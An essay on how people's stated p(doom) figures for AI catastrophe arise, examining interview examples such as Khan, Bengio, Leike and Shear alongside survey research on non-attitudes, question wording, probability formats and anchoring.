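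People who ask the question expect a number from 0 to 100. Levin wrote that when it came up again she realised there was "no way to avoid giving an answer". She wondered whether "the end" was supposed to include mass unemployment or an economic crisis. Then she said maybe twenty, mainly because she is an optimistic person.

By her account, everyone there understood that a person's number "doesn't really say much". They asked anyway and teased one another about the answers. Diana, a product manager whose own figure was 35 percent, pointed out that Kevin gave about 60 percent but had just bought a Tesla, so perhaps he didn't believe it.

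The scale had changed by the time it reached this party. Levin's ran from 0, meaning that AI will bring only good, to 100, meaning that humanity is going to be destroyed, so it measured how pessimistic someone was. Someone who expected AI to cause great misery but was sure that it would leave humanity alive and in control might answer 50 on Levin's scale, but would have to answer 0 on a true probability scale. Business Insider's "score out of 100" and Sirota's "not a doomer" suggest a similar shift. The rationalists had wanted a number they could revise in the light of evidence, but some of the people exchanging it had come to use it to place a person on one side or the other.

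### Why it suited interviewers

The trouble Adams had with Yudkowsky is common when a generalist interviews a specialist. The guest makes a long technical argument, and the host doesn't know enough to test it. The host can still ask for a probability, which takes a few seconds, requires no knowledge of machine learning, and makes the guest sum up the argument in a form any listener can follow.

Asking every guest for a P(doom) also gives a show some continuity. The host can tell each guest what the last one said, and listeners can rank a regulator, a streamer and a computer scientist on the same scale. The ranking is unreliable because the guests may have different outcomes and periods in mind. The host doesn't have to mention this, and working out what each guest meant would take several more questions and make the segment much less lively.

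An interview is also easier to advertise with a number than with an argument. Christiano talked to Bankless for an hour and 50 minutes, and Hoffman built the advertisement for the episode around "10-20%". In 2025 Shapira called an interview with the computer scientist David Duvenaud "Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)". Potential viewers can see from such a title how worried the guest is, even if they haven't heard of him.

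This gives guests who want people to remember their opinion a reason to give a number, even a rough one. Pichai's answer contained more reasoning than "10%" would have, but it is hard to quote and impossible to rank. One online list of published p(doom) values includes a figure from that conversation, but it is Fridman's.

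## What did people say when asked, and did they have a number before?

Nobody can check what a podcast guest thought about AI catastrophe before the interview, but people who already had an estimate often leave evidence of it. A guest probably had the number beforehand if they had published it earlier, can build it up from smaller estimates, or give the same number again later.

An earlier publication is the best evidence that someone had a number before being asked. Joseph Carlsmith gave his estimate in a 2021 report, two years before podcast hosts took an interest in the question. Someone who can break a number into parts has usually thought about it, although they might have named a total first and then found parts that fit. Repeating the same number is weaker evidence still, because a guest can make up a number in one interview and remember it for the next.

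Someone who fails all three tests may still have had a number, since most people never publish their opinions. Others have an opinion but no number. They may have thought for years that AI is dangerous but probably manageable, and only come up with "10%" when an interviewer asked.

### Numbers given on the spot

When the hosts of *Hard Fork* asked Lina Khan for her p(doom) at the end of a November 2023 interview, she suggested it was low but gave no number. They asked, "Are you zero?" and she said, "Maybe like 15%." Earlier in the interview, she had said she was glad that such risks were outside her job at the Federal Trade Commission.

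It is hard to answer "Are you zero?" without a number, because saying yes sounds complacent and saying no more or less commits the guest to naming another figure. Khan's 15% is about one chance in seven, close to the one-in-six odds of losing at Russian roulette. That is a strange estimate from someone who had hedged low and was glad to leave the problem to other people. She probably thought the danger was real but fairly unlikely, and 15 sounds modest on a scale that goes up to 100.

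She could also have had 15% in mind all along and been reluctant to share it, as Schumer was a few weeks later. A regulator has good reasons to be careful about giving odds of catastrophe on a podcast. But "maybe like" doesn't sound like someone quoting a figure she had used before.

People who work on AI risk do not always have a number ready either. In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, how likely she personally was to die from AI before 2100. In her reply, which appears in *If Anyone Builds It*, she said that 2100 was very far away, given how quickly the technology was developing, and then, "off the top of my head", put the chance at "like 20 percent or something".

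Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on reducing the risks of powerful technologies, so she certainly had opinions about this. But the question was odd because it was about her own death. She could die from AI in 2080 only if she lived until then, and AI could also kill her in an accident that left the rest of humanity unharmed. Even if she already had a probability for human extinction, she would have needed a new one for this. Her 20% nonetheless appears on a page of p(doom) estimates, next to figures for humanity as a whole.

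At the San Francisco party that Levin describes, the guests knew other people's numbers by heart. Diana, the product manager, put Elon Musk at 20 to 30 percent, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 50 percent and Yudkowsky at 95 percent. Levin called her own 20 percent "relatively low", which it was for that room, though it would have been high among the researchers who replied to Kruel in 2011.

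The Business Insider writer probably made up "maybe 0.05" on the spot too, because anyone who had used their own number before would probably have noticed that readers could take it in two ways.

### Numbers that came in parts

Yoshua Bengio's answer was very different. When he gave the ABC a figure of about 20% in July 2023, he could say what went into it:

- a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level ability within a decade
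- a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, then turns the technology against humanity on a large scale
- a 50% chance that humanity's defences fail

Multiplying them gives 20% only if the middle figure is 80%:

50% × 80% × 50% = 20%

Bengio's middle figure, "more than 50%," allows an answer anywhere from about 13%, if he meant 51%, to 25%, if he meant 100%. He must have had something near 80% in mind to end up at 20%.

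Because he gave the parts, a listener can calculate more than the total. The 50% for human-level AI covers only ten years. Without it, the other two numbers give 80% × 50%, or 40%, his implied probability of catastrophe once such AI exists. A listener who thinks humanity would defend itself successfully three times out of four can replace the last 50% with 25%, which lowers the total from 20% to 10%.

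Bengio had also been worrying about this before the interview. According to If Anyone Builds It, he said he had spent a few weeks asking people to convince him that there was no need to worry, because he would be "so much happier", and that nobody had managed it. He then said, "I got around, like, 20 percent", which sounds like an estimate he had already worked out. He may have reached it only that week, but he does not seem to have come up with it in response to the reporter's question.

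The component probabilities people give for their p(doom) are weaker evidence when they already had a total. In June 2025 Liam, who writes the blog *The LimeStack*, published "My P(doom) is 3.38%. Here's Why." He admitted that, like many people, he had got his p(doom) "mostly through vibes". He decided to work it out properly after debating Liron Shapira at a conference.

Shapira uses a list of eleven claims that he calls the "Doom Train". He argues that anyone who does not expect doom must believe at least one of them. Liam treated one claim as a duplicate and another as mostly irrelevant, and gave each of the remaining nine a probability of being true. The last column of this table shows the probability that all the claims up to that row are false, in which case doom is still possible.

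| Claim | Liam's probability that it is true | Chance that all claims so far are false |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 85% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 84% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 83% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 58% |
| Humans would spot and stop a misaligned AI | 20% | 47% |
| The most powerful AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 23% |
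| People can align a superintelligence | 20% | 19% |
| Once they have done so, the future will be good | 80% | 4% |
| A misaligned superintelligence would spare humanity | 1% | 4% |

The unrounded result is 3.7%, close enough to 3.38% that Liam seems to have multiplied in much the same way. If so, he made a mistake, because the 80% is the chance of a good future if people succeed in aligning a superintelligence, and that row assumes they have failed. Without the 80%, the same probabilities give about 18%.

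Liam had a p(doom) before he wrote the post, but his detailed estimate was not much firmer than his earlier, vibes-based one. The 80%, which cuts the answer by a factor of five, was by his own account "based on nothing but vibes". He then debated Shapira again on *Doom Debates*, where he revised some of the parts after about 56 minutes and his p(doom) rose to 8%. That is a bigger change than it sounds, because the odds went from about 1 in 29 to about 1 in 12, as they would if he had learned something two and a half times as likely to be true in a doomed world as in a safe one.

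People can also show that they have had a number for some time by saying how it has changed. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80% and had been about 20% two years earlier. He could be misremembering, but people who have just made up a figure don't usually say what it used to be. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave 70% in 2023 and 70 to 80% in 2025. His number stayed roughly the same for two years, but that alone can't show that he had it before anyone asked.

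### What does "10 to 90%" mean?

In August 2023 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed Jan Leike, then one of the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which was researching how to get AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. Wiblin asked Leike for his p(doom), which Wiblin explained as "the probability that you'd assign to a very bad outcome from AI", and whether it had gone up or down over the past year.

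Leike declined to give a number. He did not think the question was very useful, because his answer would depend more on his mood than on any fact about the world. He said the future could go very well or very badly and individual researchers could affect which happened, so he preferred to ask how to improve the odds.

He also had a mathematical objection. The future could go in many different ways, and an accurate p(doom) has to "integrate" over all of them. That means taking each possible future, multiplying its probability by the chance that it ends in doom, and adding up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only three:

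- Careful development has a 50% chance of happening and then a 5% chance of ending in doom, which contributes 2.5%.
- A commercial race has a 40% chance of happening and then a 30% chance of ending in doom, which contributes 12%.
- A war between countries with advanced AI has a 10% chance of happening and then a 60% chance of ending in doom, which contributes 6%.

The total is 20.5%. The real calculation would involve a vast number of futures, and nobody knows their probabilities. Leike doubted that the result would help anyone even if he could get it right.

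Wiblin then said he had not spent much time trying to pin down his own p(doom), but guessed it was between 10% and 90%. He thought this made reducing the risk extremely important but still left hope, and that where the number fell within the range would not change what he did from day to day. Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too."

Leike's "10 to 90%" was Wiblin's range, which Leike accepted after declining to answer the question. Holden Karnofsky had used the same two limits a year earlier. *If Anyone Builds It* prints Wiblin's guess and Leike's agreement but omits that Leike had declined to answer. Leike also never said whether his p(doom) had gone up or down.

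He did have an opinion. Right after agreeing to the range, he went back to listing reasons for optimism and said his team's approach was "pretty likely" to work. Recording his answer as 50%, the midpoint of 10 and 90, would probably make him sound more pessimistic than he was, although his team's success wouldn't rule out an AI catastrophe caused by misuse or war.

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, gave a range, which he called his "bid-ask spread", because he objects to single numbers. On *The Logan Bartlett Show* in July 2023, he called AI "pretty inherently dangerous" and put the odds of disaster at 5 to 50%. Good Morning America reported this when OpenAI made him its interim chief executive that November. He accepted Yudkowsky's argument but not his certainty, according to remarks quoted by 404 Media.

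In a market, the bid is the most anyone will currently pay for something and the ask is the least anyone will sell it for. Shear explained the comparison in *If AI were up to Emmett Shear*, an interview that the financial technology company Mercury published in December 2023. He said that a transaction has a price but a commodity has only a spread between bid and ask, and that beliefs should work the same way. For the £1 ticket on doom, that means a buying price of 5 pence and a selling price of 50 pence.

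People who prefer single numbers can reply that if Shear thinks every value from 5 to 50% is equally reasonable, he should take the average, 27.5%, and trade at that price. He could answer that he has no grounds for thinking them equally reasonable either.

The Mercury interviewer began one question with "I know you don't want to give probabilities" and then asked how likely it was that people would be locked into a path to misaligned AI once self-improving AI passed a certain threshold. Shear said it depended a lot on how they got there, and gave a range of 1 to 50%.

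Since July the top of his range had stayed at 50%, while the bottom had fallen from 5% to 1%. If anything, the bottom should have risen, because his July estimate was of the overall chance of doom, which includes the chance that nobody builds such an AI, while in December the interviewer told him to assume that somebody had. He may have become more optimistic, he may have included people misusing AI in July, or he may have meant "anything from small to large" both times. His method was more consistent than his numbers, since he defended giving a range in the same terms on both occasions.

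In the same interview, Shear gave a 90% confidence interval of four to 40 years for the arrival of general AI. He noted that it is easy to be right with a wide enough interval, such as one day to 10,000 years, and hard to narrow it. We will eventually find out whether four to 40 years was right, but we can't check "1 to 50%" the same way, because whether or not doom happens, the outcome will be compatible with every probability in that range.

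Ranges like these can mean several things:

- **"I haven't worked it out."** Wiblin said he had not spent much time pinning down his p(doom). He might have given a narrower range after a weekend of thinking.
- **"I have no single number."** Shear's spread was meant to describe his belief. More thought might narrow it, but he would not expect it to shrink to a point.
- **"It depends on what people do."** Leike thought that people would decide which way things went. On this reading, 10% might be the risk if they act well and 90% the risk if they don't.

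A listener who hears only "10 to 90%" can't tell which of these the speaker has in mind. Leike's range is still enough for a charity that would fund safety research at any risk above 1%, but it is almost useless to a government that would ban a technology only if the risk was above 30%. The range excludes Yudkowsky and Andreessen, but it includes Bengio at 20%, Kokotajlo at 70% and the entrepreneur Emad Mostaque, who gave 50% in 2024.

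### "Non-zero" and almost zero

Some leaders of AI companies accept that there is a risk but won't put a figure on it. In Hard Fork's *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI* (2024), Roose and Newton asked Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for his p(doom). Hassabis was unhappy with the state of the debate. He pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, disagreed about the danger, and concluded that nobody knows. He thought it made no sense to put a probability on the risk, but he was sure that it was "non-zero" and worth careful research.

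People can still give a probability when experts disagree. Someone who trusted Hinton and LeCun equally could average Hinton's 10 to 20% with LeCun's figure of almost zero and get about 7 or 8%. Hassabis might say that equal weighting is as arbitrary as any other, that he has no good way to choose a weighting, and that a figure of 7.5% would hide this. I don't think either side can prove the other wrong, but Hassabis had clearly thought about his refusal. When asked, he explained why he had no number instead of inventing one.

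Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also said in 2025 that his p(doom) was above zero, and "big enough to take seriously". The second phrase excludes negligible risks, such as one in a trillion, but how big a risk has to be before people take it seriously depends on the stakes. With about eight billion people alive, even a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million deaths on average, so Altman could have had 0.1% in mind, or 30%. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that 5% would be more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field, though Altman presumably didn't mean that the risk called for a shutdown.

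Both men run companies that build the technology, so they also have commercial and legal reasons to avoid a figure. Reporters could quote a high figure for years, and safety campaigners would attack a very low one. "Non-zero" gives both groups little to quote or attack, but we can't tell from it whether the speaker has a private number.

At the other end, published lists give LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2024, a p(doom) below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, with his explanation that doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, or about one chance in a million per century. Taken literally, then, LeCun's comparison would make his figure for this century at least a hundred times smaller than 0.01%. He probably meant that the risk was too small to worry about. The software engineer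 Grady Booch made a similar comparison, saying doom was about as likely as all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner and suffocating him.

The lists put the investor Marc Andreessen at exactly 0%. Someone who literally believed that could never change their mind, because new evidence multiplies a person's odds, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. I doubt that Andreessen meant it literally. He published a *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023, and it seems more likely that he was bluntly rejecting the whole argument.

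LeCun and Andreessen had already defended their opinion in public, and the number adds little to it. They could have conveyed nearly as much by answering no to the question "Should people worry about AI killing everyone?"

### Whose number did the question create?

Khan, Levin and the Business Insider writer seem the most likely to have come up with a number only because they were asked, since none of them showed any sign of having one before. Khan gave hers after being pressed a second time, Levin gave hers while still unsure what it meant, and the Business Insider writer may have been partly joking. All three probably already had a rough feeling that doom was unlikely, and being asked led them to put a percentage on it. Krakovna also improvised her 20%, but she had worked on the subject for years and was answering an unusual version of the question.

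The suspicion doesn't fit Bengio, or Hendrycks if he remembered his earlier figure correctly. Liam already had a number, though an interviewer changed it within an hour. Leike and Shear had opinions, but an interviewer pushed each of them to be more numerical than he wanted. Leike's case is more worrying because the only figures attached to his name came from the interviewer.

The pattern is plausible, since Khan, Levin and the Business Insider writer did not work on AI risk, while most of the people for whom there is better evidence of an earlier estimate did. But these cases can't show how common either kind of answer was. They are well known partly because the exchanges were odd or quotable. A guest who had already worked out an estimate of 3% and gave it would have attracted much less attention, and most people who declined to answer aren't on the lists. Several of the answers also come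 from 2024 or later, when guests had had more time to prepare one.

Measuring this would require choosing respondents before knowing their answers, asking some for a number and others whether they had one, and asking the same people again weeks later to see if their answers changed.

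## Can a question create the estimate it asks for?

Political scientists ran checks like these on other subjects long before anybody asked for a p(doom). Between 1956 and 1960, researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed the same group of Americans three times, at two-year intervals. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on issues like this only about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered at random.

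Suppose everyone either has a fixed opinion or picks one of two answers at random. If 6 people in 20 have a fixed opinion, all 6 will repeat it, and about half of the other 14 will repeat their answer by luck, so about 13 in 20 will give the same answer twice. That result is possible even if fewer than a third of respondents have a fixed opinion. On power and housing, Converse estimated the share at under a fifth.

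If the others had simply changed their minds, the 1956 answers should have matched the 1960 answers less closely than the 1958 answers, because people had more time to change their minds in four years than in two. On power and housing, they matched both about equally well, as random answers would. Converse called such answers non-attitudes, meaning that people gave them because they were asked, not because they already held an opinion. People gave these answers even though the interviewers had said they didn't expect everyone to have an opinion about everything.

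Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that the questions were to blame. He said they were vague enough that a person with a steady opinion could answer them differently on different days, and that the underlying opinions were much more stable than the answers. The same defence could apply to P(doom), which is also vague, as Ruth's four truthful answers showed.

In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether they agreed that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion, although there was no such law. Vagueness can't explain that result. When the interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion on the subject, the share fell to roughly one in ten or fewer.

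The people who answered may have guessed from the name what such a law might do, or judged it by who was against it, rather than choosing at random. The Washington Post tried the question again in 1995, telling some people that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act and others that the Republicans in Congress did. More people then gave an opinion, and they tended to side with their own party. They used their real opinions of Clinton and the Republicans to answer a question about a law they had never heard of.

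### When "50%" means "I don't know"

People asked for a probability can also hide that they have no opinion by answering 50%. In ordinary speech, "it's fifty-fifty" can mean that two outcomes are equally likely or simply "who knows?", and an interviewer will write down 50% in either case. In a 1999 paper on what respondents mean by 50%, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found more 50s when people had to come up with their own number than when they could mark a point on a printed scale from 0 to 100.

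People who say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "I don't know" can badly distort an average. In 1997 a large US government survey asked teenagers for the percentage chance that they would die within a year. The mean answer was close to 20%, while the true figure was below 0.1%, and many of the teenagers had said 50%. In a hypothetical group of 100 teenagers, if 70 say 3% and the other 30 say 50%, the mean is about 17%, but the median, the middle answer when they are put in order, is 3%.

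A p(doom) of 50%, like Emad Mostaque's, could therefore be a considered judgement that doom is as likely as not, or it could mean the person has no idea. A listener can tell which only by asking why the number isn't, for example, 30%.

### Asking the public about extinction

How much the public seems to think about extinction by AI depends on whether the pollster mentions it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, asked people to name three possible causes of human extinction by 2100 in their own words. About 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI, according to the research organisation Rethink Priorities. When a 2023 poll presented a list of threats, 46% said they were concerned or very concerned about extinction caused by AI, as 80,000 Hours reported in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023).

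These are different questions, since someone can worry about AI but name nuclear war, disease and climate change first. Still, most people who were worried about AI when they saw it on a list probably would not have mentioned it unprompted.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most direct test of how a question affects the probabilities people give. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a long tournament the institute held in 2022, in which experts and successful forecasters estimated risks to humanity. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute.

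When asked for a percentage, the median graduate gave a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100, and a 2% chance that AI would cause its extinction by then. Those answers sound reasonable, and other people give similar ones. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a study of 395 people in the United States, the median chance of extinction was 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. The last two estimates are roughly consistent, since a 5% risk in each century implies a 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, chance of extinction within five centuries. The respondents were also fairly confident in their answers.

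The institute then went back to its graduates and asked again in a different way. Ezra Karger, its research director, described the follow-up in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He suspected that people who name a low probability often can't tell 2% from one in 300,000. This time the graduates first saw ten events with their true probabilities, such as:

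- a fair coin landing on tails, 1 in 2
- dying from lightning at some point in one's life, 1 in 300,000
- a random newborn becoming president of the United States, 1 in 10 million

Then they filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median answer in percent | Median answer in odds, after ten examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
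| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The answers fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, a larger gap than in any ordinary disagreement about AI. Bengio's 20% and LeCun's 0.01%, for example, differ by a factor of 2,000, or just over three orders of magnitude.

### Examples or odds?

The institute showed the graduates a list of rare events and also had them answer in odds instead of percentages. Either change could have lowered their answers. To test each change separately, the institute would have needed four groups, one for each combination, but it had results for only two.

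| | Answer in percent | Answer as 1 in X |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5% | Not tried |
| Ten examples | Not tried | 1 in 15 million |

The list itself could have produced such low estimates. Anyone who thinks that extinction is less likely than a given baby becoming president has to answer below 1 in 10 million, as the median graduate did. In a later round, the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and Karger said that several people then chose the lowest number available. They seem to have wanted to give the lowest probability they could. If so, the researchers largely set the size of these people's answers by choosing the last item on the list.

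The odds format alone could also have caused the difference. Most people see percentages in elections and exam marks, where the numbers are well above 0 and well below 100, and "1 in X" in lotteries. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reviews evidence that a 5% chance sounds less likely, or less risky, than 1 in 20, although they are equal. Someone might therefore express the same worry with a higher probability in percent than in odds. This effect could plausibly double an answer, but it is hard to believe that it could multiply one by 750,000.

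Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* argued over which change had lowered the answers, and one of them designed an experiment to test this. One group would see the rare events in percentages, with death by lightning at 0.0003%. The other would see odds, but only for fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or an American dying in a car accident (1 in 100). The first group should give tiny numbers if the examples of rare events lower the answers, and the second group should if the odds format does.

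The study also had no group that answered the original question a second time, so it can't show how much people would have changed their answers anyway. People who are asked the same question again, with a page of new information, may suspect that their earlier answer was wrong.

The lower answers are not necessarily better. At a steady rate of risk, a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 would give humanity about 1,600 more years on average, and a 1-in-15-million chance would give it over a billion. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. Humans are more adaptable than most mammals, and many people think this century is unusually dangerous, so neither figure is impossible. But 5% is far above the historical rate for a species, and 1 in 15 million is far below it. Someone who had thought carefully about extinction could defend either estimate but would be unlikely to hold both.

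Morris (2023) describes this as a known difficulty in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post about the institute's plans for further tournaments. People usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but when asked to think about one, they greatly overestimate it. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the physicist associated with the idea that measuring a thing disturbs it. The institute proposed asking people only whether a risk was more or less likely than a known one, such as lightning.

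Other answers from the graduates also suggest that they hadn't worked out a view of humanity's future. Their median estimates were that humanity would go extinct in 2500 and that nine billion more people would ever be born. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, the total would reach nine billion in about 2092 and 62 billion by 2500. Medians from two different questions don't have to agree exactly, and birth rates may fall, but Williams thought nine billion looked too pessimistic even for people who expected extinction in 2500. The institute didn't ask the graduates for their reasons.

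### The same experiment, nearly, on AI researchers

College graduates might be unusually easy to sway because most of them have no reason to think about extinction. AI researchers ought to be harder to influence. In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, and it gave randomly chosen groups of them one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers.

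| What might cause it | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The medians differ by at most a factor of two and the means by at most about a third, which is tiny compared with the graduates' factor of 750,000.

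One of the differences is nevertheless illogical. If people lose control of advanced AI and it wipes them out, then AI advances have caused their extinction, so the question about control covers only some of the cases in the general question. Its mean should have been no higher, but it was 3.2 points higher. Chance would rarely produce such a gap in groups this large, and there was a similar one in the 2022 survey. A likely reason is that the phrase "inability to control" gives people a story to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in the 1990s that people often think an event more likely when someone describes in detail how it could happen.

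The 100-year limit should have lowered the answer of everyone who saw some risk after that, but the mean fell by only 1.8 points and the median stayed at 5%. Perhaps most respondents expected any catastrophe to come within a century, or perhaps they paid more attention to the word "extinction" than to the time limit.

The same survey contained a bigger effect, outside the three variants. Nearly all the researchers also answered a question in which they had to assume that AI would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run result, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The mean for extremely bad was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general question, even though assuming such powerful AI should, if anything, have raised their answers. Having to leave room for four other outcomes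 probably made people think about how likely those were.

AI researchers' answers about their own field can also change a great deal with the form of the question, as the questions about dates show. Researchers who gave the year by which there would be a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away. Those who gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years put it 34 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116. That 69-year delay is long, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

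### Why were the differences so small?

Expertise is one possible explanation. Grace and colleagues thought the researchers' knowledge and quantitative training might protect them from swings like the graduates'. They also noted that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities, which makes it less likely that a list of rare events would lower their estimates towards zero.

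But many AI experts are not experts on whether AI will kill everyone. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. A researcher who designs image classifiers knows a lot more about neural networks than a college graduate, but may have spent no more time thinking about whether AI could cause extinction.

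A simpler explanation is that AI Impacts changed its question much less than the institute did. In every version of the extinction question, the researchers typed a percentage, without a list of lightning strikes and presidents. The variants tested the effect of wording on researchers, while the institute's follow-up tested the effect of scale on graduates. When Karger gave his interview in September 2024, the institute hadn't yet tried the follow-up on experts or successful forecasters.

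An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected the estimates of the tournament's experts to shift less, because most already had considered views. The reader who had started the discussion agreed but pointed out that a shift far smaller than six orders of magnitude would still be large. If the AI researchers' median fell by a factor of only 1,000, the 5% in news reports would become 1 in 20,000.

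Round numbers can also make a group look steadier than it is. People who answer in percent mostly choose figures such as 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, so the median can only jump from one of these to another. Suppose 52 of 100 researchers say 5% or less and the other 48 say 10% or more, so the median is 5%. The median doubles if three of the 52 switch to 10%, but it doesn't change if twenty of them move from 5% to 1%.

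The survey's means are sensitive to a minority of very large answers. On the general question, such answers raised the mean to more than three times the median of 5%. Some of them were presumably deliberate estimates, but others may have been answers of 50% from people who meant that they didn't know.

### What a host adds

Interviewers asking for a p(doom) almost always leave out the steps that reduced made-up answers in these experiments. They rarely check whether the guest has a number, the way Bishop's interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion. They ask for a percentage aloud, without offering a printed scale or a comparison with lightning.

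Few people would say "nought point nought nought nought three per cent" on a podcast, so a guest who thinks that doom is possible but extremely unlikely will probably say "one per cent" or "less than one". A reader commenting on the same announcement suspected that many people hold this opinion but give wildly different numbers depending on whether the question asks for a percentage or odds. Karger used Khan's 15% as an example of how answering in percentages can lead an intelligent person who means "low" to give too high a number.

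Respondents to an online survey can pause for a minute to think, or close the page, without anyone noticing. A guest who does either disrupts the interview. None of these experiments involved a host, so applying their results to interviews is an inference, but it is hard to see why an audience would make it easier to say "I don't have an estimate".

The effect should depend on how likely the guest thinks doom is. Someone who thinks it more likely than not can say "70%" as easily as "7 in 10", and the choice of scale matters only for small risks. The institute's result therefore casts most doubt on low figures, such as 1%, 2% and 5%, from people who had never needed to distinguish between small probabilities. It gives much less reason to think that Kokotajlo's 70% would have been tiny in another format.

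### A new number can still carry an old belief

Someone who often takes the train from London to Edinburgh may never have considered how far it is. When asked, they can form an estimate from the journey time, which they know is about four and a half hours, and a guess that the train averages 90 miles an hour. They answer "about 400 miles", which is very close to the length of the line.

Rodriguez did something similar during her interview with Karger. He asked for the chance that a given American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed lower than one in a million. He told her the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000. She reasoned that people mostly don't die from lightning any more, while some are allergic to stings, and raised her answer to one in 70,000. Karger said the right answer was around one in 50,000.

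Her second answer went well past the number she had just heard because she already believed that stings kill more people than lightning. The example helped her express that belief on an unfamiliar scale. Karger thinks examples might do the same for rarer and less familiar risks, but he didn't know whether they would make people more accurate or only pull them towards the wrong number. A larger experiment was under way. Researchers can check answers about lightning and stings, but not about extinction.

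In 1992 the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed a similar account of how people answer opinion surveys. They argued that most people have a number of thoughts about a subject, some of them conflicting, rather than a finished opinion or none at all, and answer with whichever thoughts come to mind. Two people with the same thoughts about AI could therefore give different probabilities on the same afternoon if one had just watched a chatbot fail at arithmetic and the other had just read about an AI breaking into a company's computers. Jan Leike's remark that his p(doom) would depend on his mood fits this account well.

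The train journey also suggests that changing the units can help show how much of a new estimate comes from the person and how much from the question. If the interviewer had asked for kilometres, the traveller would have said about 640, which is the same distance. The graduates' estimate of extinction changed greatly with different units and a page of examples. They thought extinction this century was unlikely either way, and they could have said so without a number.

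Yoshua Bengio would probably pass the test. The three chances behind his 20% are just as easy to state as odds, so if the ABC had asked him for a 1-in-X chance, he could have multiplied them and said 1 in 5.

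## Does hearing other people's numbers change the next answer?

People asked for a p(doom) have often just heard somebody else's. Sundar Pichai had heard Lex Fridman's, and Jan Leike had heard Rob Wiblin's.

Hearing a number like this can change the next answer in at least three ways. Anchoring is an error in which the number shifts a person's estimate towards it, usually without their noticing. In deference, a person deliberately moves towards someone else's estimate because they respect that person's judgement, which can improve their own estimate. In an information cascade, people who answer in turn rely so heavily on earlier answers that their own no longer reveal what they privately think, so a hundred answers can contain no more information than two.

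### A wheel of fortune

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The experimenters first spun a wheel in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among people who got a 65. A 55-point difference between the irrelevant starting numbers went with a 20-point difference in the median estimates. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

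The hosts of *Hard Fork* asked Lina Khan "Are you zero?" before she gave her p(doom) as 15%. If the question anchored her, she might have named a higher figure without it.

People can also anchor on their own arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave another group the same numbers starting from 1. The median estimates were 2,250 for the first group and 512 for the second, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then not adjusted far enough. Someone who works out a p(doom) in their head from a chain of likely steps could make the same mistake and end up with too high a number. Seven steps that are each 90% likely have only a 48% chance of all happening, but someone who starts from 90% could easily stop at 70%.

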